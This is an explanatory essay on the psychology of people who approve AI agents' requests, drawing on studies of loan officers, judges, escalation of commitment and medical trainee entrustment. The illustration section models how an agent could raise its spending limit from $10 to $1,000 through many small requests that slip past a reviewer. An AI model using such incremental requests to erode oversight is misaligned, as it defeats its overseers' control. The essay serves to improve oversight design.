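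None of those findings concerns the penny-jar paper, but the way the two researchers handled its data gives little protection against the same problem. In *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* (2023), Uri, Joe and Leif wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors helped collect the data in the four papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors record where the data in their joint work came from, Bazerman reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four penny-jar experiments. He says he never had access to the raw data and doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the results.

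The published figures are mostly consistent. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of people, and most of the tests that compare approval rates give the stated results when recalculated. However, the test in the second experiment uses 200 decisions, although 74 people judging two estimates each make only 148. Its reported chi-squared value, 24.1, is the value you get by entering 43% and 12% as counts out of 100. The correct value is about 17.8, which is still far larger than chance would normally produce. The text also gives two approval rates for the third experiment as 56% and 16%, but the round-by-round figures work out to 58% and 15%. These errors look like ordinary carelessness. The consistency of the other figures is little reassurance, because invented data can also produce consistent statistics.

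The replication is more informative. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original result, and he lost faith in the paper's claims. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the paper, which failed. This is probably the replication of the first experiment by Fong and colleagues that appears in FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*. The database therefore has no replication clearly independent of the original authors. But Bazerman's involvement makes the failure more convincing, because he had good reason to hope for a success. A separate paper on judgements of unethical behaviour, which he wrote with Gino and Shu in 2010, also failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless*.

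The only direct test on record failed to replicate the paper's result, and the paper's surviving defender has given it up. The 28-point gap in the first experiment should therefore not be used to predict how an agent's reviewer will behave. One failed replication can't rule out a smaller effect, though, and the idea that people get used to gradual change remains plausible.

Research on people's own cheating doesn't fill the gap, because its results conflict and its participants were deciding whether to misbehave themselves, whereas a reviewer has to notice a problem in what someone else proposes. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment by Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students earned money for solving maths problems. The payment rose gradually over the rounds for some students and jumped from nothing to $2.50 per answer for others. Welsh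 and colleagues concluded that small misdeeds lead to larger ones. In the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, by contrast, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had first engaged in minor forms.

### When clearly bad cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues found that people's standards can also become stricter. They showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. About half the dots were blue throughout for some participants, while for others the share fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

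Warning participants about this shift didn't prevent it, and neither did asking and paying them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in more complex judgements. In one experiment, participants decided whether scientists should be allowed to run proposed studies, much as an ethics committee does. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

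This suggests that a reviewer's approval rate may not rise as an agent improves. Suppose the shop owner's agent used to propose several absurd purchases a week and now hardly ever does. She might start to refuse a $15 stock photo that she would once have approved, because milder requests now seem doubtful to her.

That seems to contradict the finding that people often miss rare targets, such as knives in luggage. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Wanyi Lyu, Levari and others, 2021) offers one explanation. Rarity made people report fewer targets when they learned after each answer whether they had been right, and more targets when they didn't. The people who approve an agent's actions seldom find out quickly whether they were right, so they might be expected to become stricter. But Levari's participants had to look at and judge every case, and someone who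 has stopped reading permission prompts won't become stricter about what they contain.

Levari later argued that the shift doesn't require any change in what people mean by "blue" or "unethical". In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*, from 2022, he drew on an older theory by the psychologist Allen Parducci. According to this theory, people judge how large or extreme a case is by its place among the cases they have seen:

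J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the position of the case between the lowest and highest cases, F is the share of cases that fall below it, and w is the weight a person puts on the range. J is the resulting impression of how extreme the case is. All four lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent's purchase requests run from $10 to $110, half of them are below $60, and w is 0.5. A $60 request then has R = 0.5 and F = 0.5, so J is 0.5. If large requests become rare, so that 90% are below $60, F rises to 0.9 and J to 0.7. The same $60 request now seems more extreme, although the highest and lowest requests haven't changed.

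The theory gives some indirect support to the idea behind the penny-jar experiments. If recent cases set the scale, a reviewer who has seen many inflated estimates should find another one less remarkable. But the theory gives little reason to think that small steps matter in themselves. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots rare suddenly instead of gradually, people's judgements still shifted. The shift depended on the mix of cases people had seen and did not require that mix to change gradually.

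### What a reviewer compares each request with

A reviewer is most likely to judge a requested limit against the current one if she has no other figure to compare it with. A prompt that offers to raise a monthly limit from $126 to $158 draws her attention to the $32 difference, and she may not remember that the limit was $10 in the spring. Small steps should make the most difference in this situation, although the penny-jar experiments can no longer serve as evidence that they do.

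A reviewer is more likely to compare a request with the recent range when she sees many requests of different sizes and has to make a judgment of degree, such as whether a purchase is excessive. Levari's experiments were of this kind. Participants had to judge by eye whether a color was purple or blue, because nothing marked the point where one became the other.

A fixed standard should be most reliable when it is in the same units as the request and the reviewer can see it, as with "no more than $200 a month." If the standard is "reasonable business expenses," the reviewer still has to decide what is reasonable, and her sense of that may drift.

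The penny-jar participants also had a written standard, which was to approve only estimates within 10% of the truth, but they couldn't count the pennies. The shop owner can compare $251 with the $200 ceiling without estimating anything. She might still raise the ceiling, but she would know she was doing it.

### Illustration: a limit that rises from $10 to $1,000

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop owner's agent starts with a monthly spending limit of $10 and eventually asks for $1,000. It could ask for 20 increases of about 26% each, to $13, $16, $20, $25 and so on, or for two tenfold increases, to $100 and then $1,000.

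Suppose the reviewer refuses any limit above her written ceiling or, if she has none, any limit more than 50% above whatever she compares it with. The limit stops rising once she refuses an increase.

| What she compares the request with | 20 small steps | Two large steps |
|---|---|---|
| The current limit | Approves every step and reaches $1,000 | Refuses $100 and stays at $10 |
| The average of up to five recent limits | Refuses $20 and stays at $16 | Refuses $100 and stays at $10 |
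| A written ceiling of $200 | Refuses $251 and stays at $200 | Approves $100, refuses $1,000 and stays at $100 |

If she looks only at the current limit, the outcome depends on the number of steps. Twelve equal percentage increases could raise the limit from $10 to $1,000 without any exceeding 50%. Considering earlier limits as well would slow the climb but not prevent it. If she compares each request with the average of the last five limits, the agent could still reach $1,000 in 33 steps.

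With the written ceiling, she answers a request for the same amount the same way on either route. The final limits differ only because the agent never asked for $200 on the second route.

Levari's results lead to a different prediction, which depends on how often she sees large requests. On the longer route, seven of the 20 requests are above $200, all at the end. If she keeps reviewing such requests, they will come to seem normal, and she should judge fewer of them excessive. On the shorter route she sees only one such request, which is too few to change her sense of what is normal.

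An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing one group the 20 amounts in rising order and another group the same amounts shuffled. If people judge each request against the last, they should approve the large amounts much less often in the shuffled series, where many come right after small ones. If the overall mix matters more, the order should make less difference.

Real reviewers are also less predictable than the one in the table, and a longer series gives them more chances to refuse. Suppose she has a 50% chance of approving each of the two large steps. The agent then reaches $1,000 a quarter of the time. To do better with 20 small steps, it needs her to approve each one more than about 93% of the time, because:

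0.933²⁰ ≈ 0.25

If reviewers approved each step 90% of the time, the agent would get through every step only 12% of the time. At the two approval rates that Anthropic has published for permission prompts in Claude Code, 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August, its chance would be 23% and 54%. Reviewers would probably give a request to raise a spending limit more thought than a routine prompt, but an agent that can ask again after a refusal would have a better chance.

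## Loan officers judging new applicants and earlier borrowers

A reviewer may raise one agent's spending limit in steps, but she also answers many unrelated requests. Bank loan officers make both kinds of decision. They judge applications from strangers one after another, and they decide whether to lend more to existing borrowers. An officer who has just approved one stranger is a little less likely to approve the next. When a borrower struggles, she may be more willing to lend to him again if she approved his earlier loan, although the evidence for that is mixed.

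### One stranger after another

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for links between successive decisions by loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires. The lending data come from an experiment that Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran in India with 188 working loan officers. In each session, an officer read six real small-business loan applications in random order and approved or rejected each one. Banks had already processed these applications, and the experimenters counted a loan as good if the bank had made it and the borrower had not defaulted.

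The officers' pay depended on the session. Under the flat scheme, they earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. Under the strongest scheme, they earned 50 rupees for approving a good loan and lost 100 for approving a bad one. A third scheme fell between these two.

Loan officers on flat pay were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved the previous one. The drop was 23 points among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions. When pay depended on accuracy, the drop shrank to about 5 points in this group and disappeared among officers as a whole.

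The design could have produced some of this pattern by itself, because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. After a good loan, three of the other five were good (60%), and after a bad one, four of five were (80%). An officer who always recognised a good loan would therefore have tended to alternate. But these officers were not very accurate. With flat pay, they approved 86% of the good loans and 72% of the bad ones, so a loan they approved was only about 20 points more likely to be good than one they rejected. The alternation in quality would then lower the next approval rate by:

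0.20 × 0.20 × 0.14 ≈ 0.006

The second factor is the 20-point fall in the share of good loans after a good one, and the third is the 14-point gap between the officers' two approval rates. Multiplying the three gives about half a percentage point, far short of 8. Two facts count against the possibility that officers worked out the pattern and reasoned from it. The experimenters had told them that the files came at random from a large pool, and the officers with the most money at stake, who would have had the best reason to use the pattern, alternated less.

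Chen and colleagues examined 150,357 decisions by 357 US asylum judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges generally take them in the order they arrive. Across all the decisions, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case, which could be chance. The drop was 3.3 percentage points when the researchers left out judges with very high or very low grant rates and compared only cases of the same legal type on the same day.

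In baseball, an umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone and the batter doesn't swing. A tracking system records where each pitch went, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in the same place. Across about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the zone as for obvious ones.

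### Why a second "yes" is harder

Chen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results makes a different result more likely. They adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose half of all applications are good, so the next one always has a 50% chance of being good, whatever came before. Someone with the fallacy judges applications as if they were drawn from an urn of three good and three bad balls, with no ball put back. After one good application, she believes that two of the remaining five are good, so the next has a 40% chance. After two good ones, she puts the chance at 25%.

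She then reads the application and combines what she finds with what she expected. Her expectation affects the decision only when the case is doubtful, which fits the umpires' trouble with pitches near the edge and the finding that loan officers alternated less when they spent longer on a file. Judges with up to eight years' experience were 4.8 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case, compared with 1.6 points for more experienced judges. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced judges may have the same mistaken expectations but learn more from each case.

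The effect was about twice as large when judges heard the two cases on the same day, although that difference could be due to chance. It was 6.2 points when both applicants had the same nationality and 2.0 when they didn't.

A private quota is a less likely cause. A judge trying to grant a fixed share of cases would care how many she had recently granted, but not in which order. But a grant in the previous case reduced the chance of another grant more than a grant two cases earlier did.

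Contrast is harder to rule out, because an ordinary application may look worse right after an excellent one. If contrast were the cause, approval should be less likely after a very strong case than after a barely acceptable one. Chen and colleagues found no reliable sign of this among judges or loan officers, but their measures of quality were rough, and they accept that contrast may contribute.

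### Alternation when almost every answer is "yes"

Alternation matters much less to someone who approves nearly everything. Let a be the approval rate and d the drop in approval after a "yes". A share a of decisions follow an approval, which lowers their chance of approval by d(1 − a). The remaining 1 − a follow a refusal, which raises it by da. The share of all decisions that alternation changes is therefore:

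2 × d × a × (1 − a)

For loan officers with flat pay, the approval rate a was 0.81 and the drop d was about 0.08. These values imply that 2.5% of decisions changed, close to the 2.6% that Chen and colleagues report. For a Claude Code user who approves 97% of prompts, the same drop would change about 0.5% of decisions. Even that is probably too high, because judges who nearly always gave the same answer showed almost no alternation.

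The gambler's fallacy also predicts that a reviewer who has approved fifty harmless requests will feel that a bad one is overdue and look harder. Anthropic's testers instead refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The loan officers averaged three and a half minutes on each file, whereas a person can approve a command in seconds, and expecting a bad command can't do much to help a reviewer who has stopped reading them.

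When reviewers do read closely, alternation can cause wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. Suppose the shop owner supervises several agents and has just refused one agent's suspicious purchase. If another agent then makes an equally doubtful request, she may be slightly more likely to approve it than if she had approved the first.

### A borrower already in trouble

Sometimes a loan officer must make another decision about a borrower whose first loan has gone badly. Research on this problem began largely with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), an experiment in which 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which division of the company should receive extra money, learned that it had done well or badly, and decided how much to give it in a second round. Others read the same results but learned that a different officer had made the first choice.

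Students who had made the first choice gave the division significantly more money after bad results than students who had inherited that choice, but after good results it made no difference who had chosen. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people put in more money to prove that their first decision was right. A general wish to be consistent, one proposed cause of the foot-in-the-door effect, doesn't fit as well, because it should also have led students who had made the first choice to give more after good results.

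If the shop owner reacts the same way, her agent's failures could lead her to widen its permissions. Suppose she lets it edit pages and it breaks several. She might then let it run commands as well, instead of taking the first permission back, in the hope that it will test its own edits and justify her trust. A colleague who hadn't granted the first permission would feel less need to show that it was the right decision.

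Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, offer a simpler explanation. People who choose an option usually prefer it, while some people who inherit one would have chosen differently. Suppose students who like a division would give it $12 million in the second round, and students who don't would give it $8 million. If everyone who chose the division likes it, that group averages $12 million. If only half of the students who inherited it like it, they average $10 million. The first group gives more even though being responsible for the earlier choice didn't change how much anyone gave.

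If this explanation is right, the same gap should appear after good results, but Staw found none. Good results might have won over the students who had preferred another division, but that is an extra assumption. A study of reviewers could separate the two explanations by asking the colleague, before he sees any results, whether he would have granted the permission himself. If colleagues who say yes later respond to the agent's failures just as the owner does, preference is the better explanation.

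People also persist for reasons other than responsibility. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior*, a 1996 study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation but that neither is necessary for it. A colleague who takes over the agent could therefore persist too.

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had uneven results. The page *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists two. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 people, who put more money into more promising projects. The database records Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's (2022) result as mixed. Most recently, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility.

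A small sample is unlikely to explain the failure, since Białek and colleagues had more participants than Staw did. The responsibility effect may be real but depend on details of the task, or it may be much smaller than it first seemed, so it is not a safe basis for predicting what a particular reviewer will do.

### When someone else takes over the loans

If bank executives stay committed to problem loans because they feel responsible for them, a new executive should find it easier to admit the losses. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) tested this in *Escalation at the credit window* by following banks over time, and concluded that turnover among senior managers reduced commitment to problem loans.

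However, bad loans can be the reason a banker leaves. *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) studied nearly 1,500 Wall Street bankers between 1994 and 2014 and found that they were more likely to leave their bank after a borrower in their portfolio defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating cut. A bank with many failing loans might therefore lose executives and write off loans in the same period, even if the new executives judged the loans as the old ones had.

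Retirement at a fixed age avoids this problem because its timing doesn't depend on how the loans are doing. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (2018) studied such retirements at Indian banks. The new chief executives set aside more money for future bad loans and reduced lending, as one would expect if their predecessors had been too attached to old borrowers.

*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* gives a different reason, which is that a new chief executive may be cautious simply because they know less about the bank's loans than the previous one did. It also reports that the results can't be explained by "evergreening", or lending more to weak borrowers so that their old loans don't go bad, which is close to what escalation would look like in a bank. Bank share prices fell after the changes of chief executive, but that doesn't settle the reason for the caution, since investors could have been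 reacting to newly revealed losses or to the loss of business.

A change of reviewer may therefore reduce support for an agent without improving the decision. If a colleague takes over from the shop owner and withdraws the agent's permission to run commands, he may be seeing a problem that she had explained away, or he may not know that she had already found and fixed its cause. Telling which would require checking how the agent does on the same work afterwards, or giving the colleague her notes and seeing whether he still withdraws the permission.

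### Checks that change what people report

Organisations that try to prevent escalation can create new problems. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) describe the intended and unintended consequences of one organisation's attempt to reduce irrational commitment.

People under closer control may report less honestly. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that internal control in small-business lending led loan officers to propose inflated credit ratings for their clients. An officer who expects a colleague to lower a client's rating has a reason to start higher, so the second check may correct only the inflation it caused.

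Suppose the shop grows and an employee supervises the agent. If a manager takes over whenever she reports a serious mistake, she has a reason to describe a broken checkout page as a minor fault. *The Digital Apprentice* proposes a system that automatically lowers an agent's autonomy when quality drops. That system has the same weakness if the person rating the work wants the agent to keep its permissions. Measures that don't depend on the supervisor's judgement, such as an automatic count of failed payments, would be harder to play down.

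### Remedies that worked in experiments

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people respond to bad results. The three that worked best were making failure less threatening to the person who had made the decision, setting minimum targets in advance with a change of policy if the project missed them, and judging people on how they made their decisions instead of how those decisions turned out.

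Judging people by results can make them less careful once a project is failing. If the shop's manager judges the employee only by whether the agent succeeds, stopping it would confirm her failure, while giving it another chance might still rescue her record. She can do well by ending a bad trial early if he instead judges her by whether she read the logs, tested the agent's work and looked for reasons to stop. Telling her at the start that a failed trial won't count against her would help for the same reason, and would also reduce the temptation to play down mistakes.

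A target differs because the employee chooses it before she has anything to defend. She could decide that the agent will lose its editing permission if more than two of its first 100 edits damage a page. An agent whose edits each have an independent 5% chance of causing damage would lose the permission about 88% of the time, and one with a 1% chance would lose it about 8% of the time. If she looks into the better agent's failures and excuses them, she may be right, but she could make the same excuses for the worse one.

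An organisation can also have different people make the first decision and the later ones. Evidence from Indian banks suggests a drawback, since the people who take over may be more cautious only because they know less.

### When it makes sense to continue

Continuing to support a failing project isn't always a mistake. Early results are often ambiguous, and waiting can be worthwhile if it reveals what went wrong. American government support for the insurer AIG grew from $85 billion to $172 billion as new problems arose, when it was very uncertain whether the company could repay. AIG eventually repaid the government, which made a profit. That doesn't prove the decision was sound, but it shows why such support can't automatically be counted as an error.

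The same reasoning applies to the shop owner. Her agent has broken several pages, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that her instructions were to blame. If so, she can correct them and the agent will save her $60 a month. If the agent is at fault, it will cost her $100 a month in repairs. She will find out which is true after one more month, and she is planning for a year.

| Her decision | Expected result over the year |
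|---|---|
| Stop now | $0 |
| Continue for a month, then stop if the agent is at fault | 0.4 × $720 − 0.6 × $100 = $228 gained |
| Continue for the whole year whatever happens | 0.4 × $720 − 0.6 × $1,200 = $432 lost |

She should continue for a month even though the agent is probably at fault. Continuing is worthwhile only because she is willing to stop when the month is over. The hours she has already spent setting up the agent don't count, because she can't get them back whatever she decides.

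This reply explains why sensible people often continue, but not Staw's result. A colleague with the same information should make the same calculation and reach the same answer, whereas Staw's students gave different amounts depending on who had made the first choice. The fair test of escalation is therefore whether the owner and the colleague disagree, and whether the owner stops after the month she gave herself.

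The value of waiting also supports keeping a permission more than widening it. The owner can learn whether her instructions were to blame while the agent has the same access as before. Letting it run commands at the same time would put more at risk and make it harder to tell which change had helped. Wider permission may be the right response if the limit itself caused the failure. For example, if the agent broke pages because it couldn't test them, the owner could let it run tests on a copy of the site, and she should be able to say in advance what improvement she expects.

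### Requests from many agents and permissions for one

These two kinds of lending decision suggest different problems for a person who supervises several agents. If five agents send her unrelated requests, she is like the officer with six applications from strangers, and her answer to one request may make her slightly more likely to give the opposite answer to the next. If she is deciding how much more to let one agent do, she is like the officer with an existing borrower, and her part in the earlier decision may affect her judgement.

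| The earlier request she approved | What the research suggests about the next one |
|---|---|
| From another agent, shortly before | She may be slightly less likely to approve it |
| From the same agent, with good results | She should be no more generous than a colleague with the same log |
| From the same agent, with bad results | She may be more generous than that colleague |

The middle row matters most for permissions that widen in steps, because people usually widen them while things are going well. Staw found no effect of responsibility after good results, so if an owner keeps granting more to an agent that does good work, escalation of commitment is a poor explanation, and learning or habituation is a better one. Escalation becomes a concern when the agent fails and the owner has to decide whether to take back a permission she granted.

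It is less clear whether a reviewer treats routine prompts from one agent like new applicants or like earlier borrowers. Fifty requests to run tests come from the same source, but she may treat each as a separate case, and no single approval commits her to much. The asylum court results suggest that she would be most likely to alternate between approving and rejecting when the requests are similar and close together. Under the same conditions, habituation makes her stop reading them, and Anthropic's testers suggest that habituation is usually the stronger effect.

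## Doctors deciding how much a trainee may do alone

Hospitals have to give trainee doctors more independence because the trainees will eventually work alone. Medical educators use the word *entrustment* for a decision to let a trainee do something with less supervision. They divide clinical work into *entrustable professional activities*, such as managing a patient with a blocked airway, and make a separate entrustment decision for each one. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes these activities, which are pieces of work, from competencies, which are qualities of the learner.

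The usual scale, described by the medical educator Olle ten Cate, has five levels. The wording below follows *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a study of ear, nose and throat training in Taiwan.

| Level | What the trainee does | A similar arrangement for the shop owner's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes | Reads the site's files |
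| 2 | Acts under direct, proactive supervision | Edits pages while she approves each change |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor who responds when needed | Edits pages and asks her when unsure |
| 4 | Practises independently | Edits pages without asking |
| 5 | Supervises junior trainees | Directs other agents |

Taiwan's programmes expect a trainee to manage airway patients at level 2 in the third year after medical school and at level 5 in the seventh. For facial plastic surgery, they expect only level 4 by the end of training. *The Digital Apprentice* proposes that an AI agent likewise progress separately in each skill.

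Five levels can be too few for beginners. *Bridging the gap* describes an emergency department where first-year doctors must be supervised at all times, so they cannot reach level 4. It proposes three finer steps between levels 2 and 3 so that supervisors can still recognise progress.

### One task today or every task from now on

Supervisors make most entrustment decisions on the spot. A senior doctor who lets a trainee stitch a wound this afternoon is delegating "this task at this point in time", in the words of *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, and sets no precedent. A committee can also formally decide that the trainee may do all such work "from here on in" at a stated level of supervision. This is the same as the difference between approving a single permission prompt from an AI agent and giving the agent standing permission.

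*Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* compares the formal decision about a trainee's autonomy to a licence that covers one activity. A team typically makes this decision, using evidence from many occasions. In Claude Code, by contrast, one person can grant a lasting permission in seconds.

Supervisors still make daily decisions about how much a trainee may do alone, even after a formal decision has been made. Dutch training programmes in obstetrics and gynaecology have used formal entrustment for more than ten years. In theory, a supervisor there only has to check whether the resident (a doctor in specialist training) already holds permission for the activity, but according to *Formal Versus Informal Judgments*, supervisors also weigh other factors in practice.

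The residents also have to judge when they need help. In interviews for *Residents' Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training*, some found their new autonomy unsettling, and several felt they had to justify asking for supervision in fairly simple cases. Working with a distant supervisor was harder in university hospitals, where cases are more complex. A standing rule for an agent allows the same command in simple and complicated cases, with no further judgement about whether help is needed unless the agent stops to ask.

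### What a supervisor weighs

*Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student who is about to question a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor could sit in, or wait outside and judge from the student's summary. If the patient were a 49-year-old man with chest pain, the same supervisor might want to be in the room because a missed detail could be fatal, even though the student's ability is the same. The needs of the service matter too, since a supervisor with a full waiting room has a reason to delegate that is unrelated to the student.

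How much a trainee may do alone also depends on the supervisor's habits. The review *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* describes a range from micromanagers, who entrust very little, to minimalists, who allow almost total autonomy. Trainees under micromanagers become frustrated and are poorly prepared for independent practice. Trainees under minimalists can feel overwhelmed, and their patients are less safe.

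When supervisors have little direct experience with a trainee, they look for other evidence. In an example in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, an emergency doctor has to supervise an orthopaedic resident he has never worked with. His colleagues say she seems professional but worry about how she handles undiagnosed patients. He has also regretted giving autonomy to residents from other specialties, so he is cautious in deciding how much she may do alone.

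The emergency doctor's regrets make him stricter, whereas Staw's business students gave more money to a division they had chosen when it did badly. This difference makes sense if people commit more to defend an earlier choice, because the doctor has made no earlier choice about this resident. A shop owner whose last agent damaged her site might likewise be strict with its replacement, even if she had kept making excuses for the old one. How much the bad experience should count depends on how similar the two agents are.

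### How far supervisors disagree

In *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters* (Humphrey-Murto, D'Aoust and colleagues, 2025), 57 doctors at five Canadian universities watched the same five videos of one resident treating patients. After each video, they rated how much supervision he needed, from 1 (they would have to do the task themselves) to 5 (they wouldn't need to be there). The standard deviation of the ratings for a single video was between 0.70 and 0.85 levels. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, two doctors picked at random would differ by 0.8 to 1 level on average. One level is, for example, the difference between prompting the resident from time to time and standing by just in case.

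Chen, Hsieh and colleagues examined disagreement among supervisors in ordinary work, using 45,526 ratings that 448 supervisors gave 466 residents. Differences among residents accounted for 26.9% of the variation. Differences in supervisors' overall strictness accounted for 10.8%, and particular supervisors seeing particular residents differently accounted for 10.4%. The largest share, 40.1%, was unexplained and reflects the patient, the day and error. It probably also includes the residents' progress, because the ratings span nearly four years and the model has no term for time.

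These shares put a limit on what one supervisor can establish. The study's Phi coefficient measures how much of the variation in residents' average ratings reflects lasting differences among the residents. With k supervisors and an unlimited number of ratings, activities and settings, its formula reduces to:

Φ = 26.9 / (26.9 + 21.2/k)

The 21.2 is the sum of the two supervisor shares. With one supervisor, Phi can't exceed 0.56 however often she watches, while with five it could reach 0.86. For realistic numbers of supervisors and ratings, the study's projected Phi is 0.65 with ten ratings from three supervisors and 0.76 with twenty from five.

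No two supervisors in Taiwan rated the same encounter, so they may have seemed to disagree partly because they saw different patients, or saw a resident at different stages of training. But the Canadian doctors disagreed even about the same videos. If people who review agents differ as much, a second reviewer would add information that more reviews by the first can't.

### The effect of the work seen just before

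A supervisor's standard also depends on the performances she has recently seen. In an experiment by Yeates and colleagues, which Humphrey-Murto and colleagues cite, 41 experienced doctors from England and Wales watched three videos of either good or poor trainees. All then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale. Doctors who had seen good trainees gave an average score of 2.7, and those who had seen poor ones gave 3.4.

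That difference changed many of the verdicts. Doctors who had first seen good trainees failed 55% of the borderline performances and passed 8%, with the rest scored in between. Those who had first seen poor trainees failed 24% and passed about 40%.

*The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review, reports the same contrast effect in clinical and non-clinical exams and in several places. It also reports that examiners show little awareness of their own susceptibility to it, so telling them to be fair may not help much.

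The loan officers' decisions shifted in the same direction, and the gambler's fallacy could be a cause here too. Whatever the cause, a shop owner who tries three bad agents and then a mediocre one risks giving the mediocre one too much freedom.

### Reports of earlier work

Reading a report on a trainee's earlier work often pulls ratings towards the report, which is the opposite of the effect of watching that work. In *How Biased Are You?*, Shaw, Wood and colleagues (2021) gave some doctors a good report on a trainee and others a bad one before they watched six videos. On a nine-point scale of clinical skill, average scores were 5.97 after the good report and 5.29 after the bad one. The gap of 0.68 points, about 0.8 standard deviations, is large for such ratings. Of the 28 doctors who read a report, 22 had guessed the purpose of the study, and half believed the report hadn't influenced them.

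Other experiments disagree about whether prior information about a trainee biases raters. Humphrey-Murto and colleagues cite Seehusen and colleagues, who found a bias even when raters learned only that a resident was "above average" or "below average", and Dory and colleagues, who found none. The reports in Dory's experiment described minor weaknesses, which might explain the null result.

Humphrey-Murto and colleagues showed 57 doctors videos of a resident. Beforehand, 19 of the doctors read a very good report on the resident, 19 read a very bad one and 19 read none. The average supervision rating was highest after the bad report, at 3.62, compared with 3.42 after the good report and 3.26 with no report, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

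The researchers point out that their study was too small, and that it would take close to 200 doctors per group to detect a difference of the size they saw. But a small study can still rule out a large effect. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, a good report had an advantage of −0.20 levels over a bad one, with a 95% interval from about −0.53 to 0.13. On the nine-point scale that Shaw and colleagues also used, the interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.4, which excludes Shaw and colleagues' estimate of 0.68. That estimate is also uncertain, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

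The reports may have had little effect because many doctors didn't believe them. Only 23 of the 38 doctors who read a report called it credible, and those who didn't believe it mostly said that it didn't match what they saw. If so, they were right to give it less weight. Disbelief is a better explanation than another that has been suggested, that contrast between the videos masked the effect of the reports. The doctors did rate the first video much higher than the second, although all five were meant to show average work. But contrast can't explain the ratings of the first video itself, which were 3.84 after the good report and 4.00 after the bad one.

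A report may also matter less as direct evidence accumulates. In an older experiment by Hanges and colleagues, students read about an employee's good or bad record, then nine descriptions of work of the opposite quality. The record biased their first rating, but the bias was gone by the fourth.

Medical schools disagree about whether to pass on such reports, and about half of those in the United States say they do. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on helping struggling trainees, advises schools to share the information very cautiously, because withholding it delays help but sharing it can stigmatise the trainee. In *Learner handover: Perspectives and recommendations from the front-line*, 86% of participants worried that inaccurate information would bias later assessments. *Learner Handover: Who Is It Really For?* (2021) found that supervisors use the information to feel less insecure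 about entrusting work to a trainee.

Someone who takes over an agent from a colleague needs some account of its record, just as a banker needs one when inheriting a colleague's loans. The experiments suggest that the colleague's praise could influence the new overseer's first decisions, and that this influence should weaken as she watches the agent work. If she grants the agent a permission on the first day, she will not yet have seen enough of its work to correct for the praise.

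### Reluctance to fail a trainee

Medical educators call it "failure to fail" when a supervisor passes a trainee who should not have passed. A supervisor who gives a failing mark may have to explain it to the trainee, document the reasons and defend them in an appeal. Passing the trainee avoids all of this, but later supervisors and patients bear the consequences.

Humphrey-Murto and colleagues' results may show some of this reluctance. On the second video, the doctors wrote an average of 5.57 negative comments and 1.13 positive ones, yet gave an average score of 5.05 out of 9, which counts as satisfactory. They may have been too kind, or they may have thought the work was good enough for a trainee but still left plenty to improve. The researchers also cite a study by Cook and colleagues in which written feedback included weaknesses that the ratings didn't reflect. In the video experiment,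 nobody had to face the resident afterwards, so the usual social pressure was mostly absent.

Averaging ratings from several assessors corrects for one person's leniency better than for leniency they all share. Suppose a resident works at level 2.5 and each supervisor adds half a level out of kindness. The average will be 3 whether there are two supervisors or twenty. Phi wouldn't show the problem either, because it measures how supervisors differ from one another.

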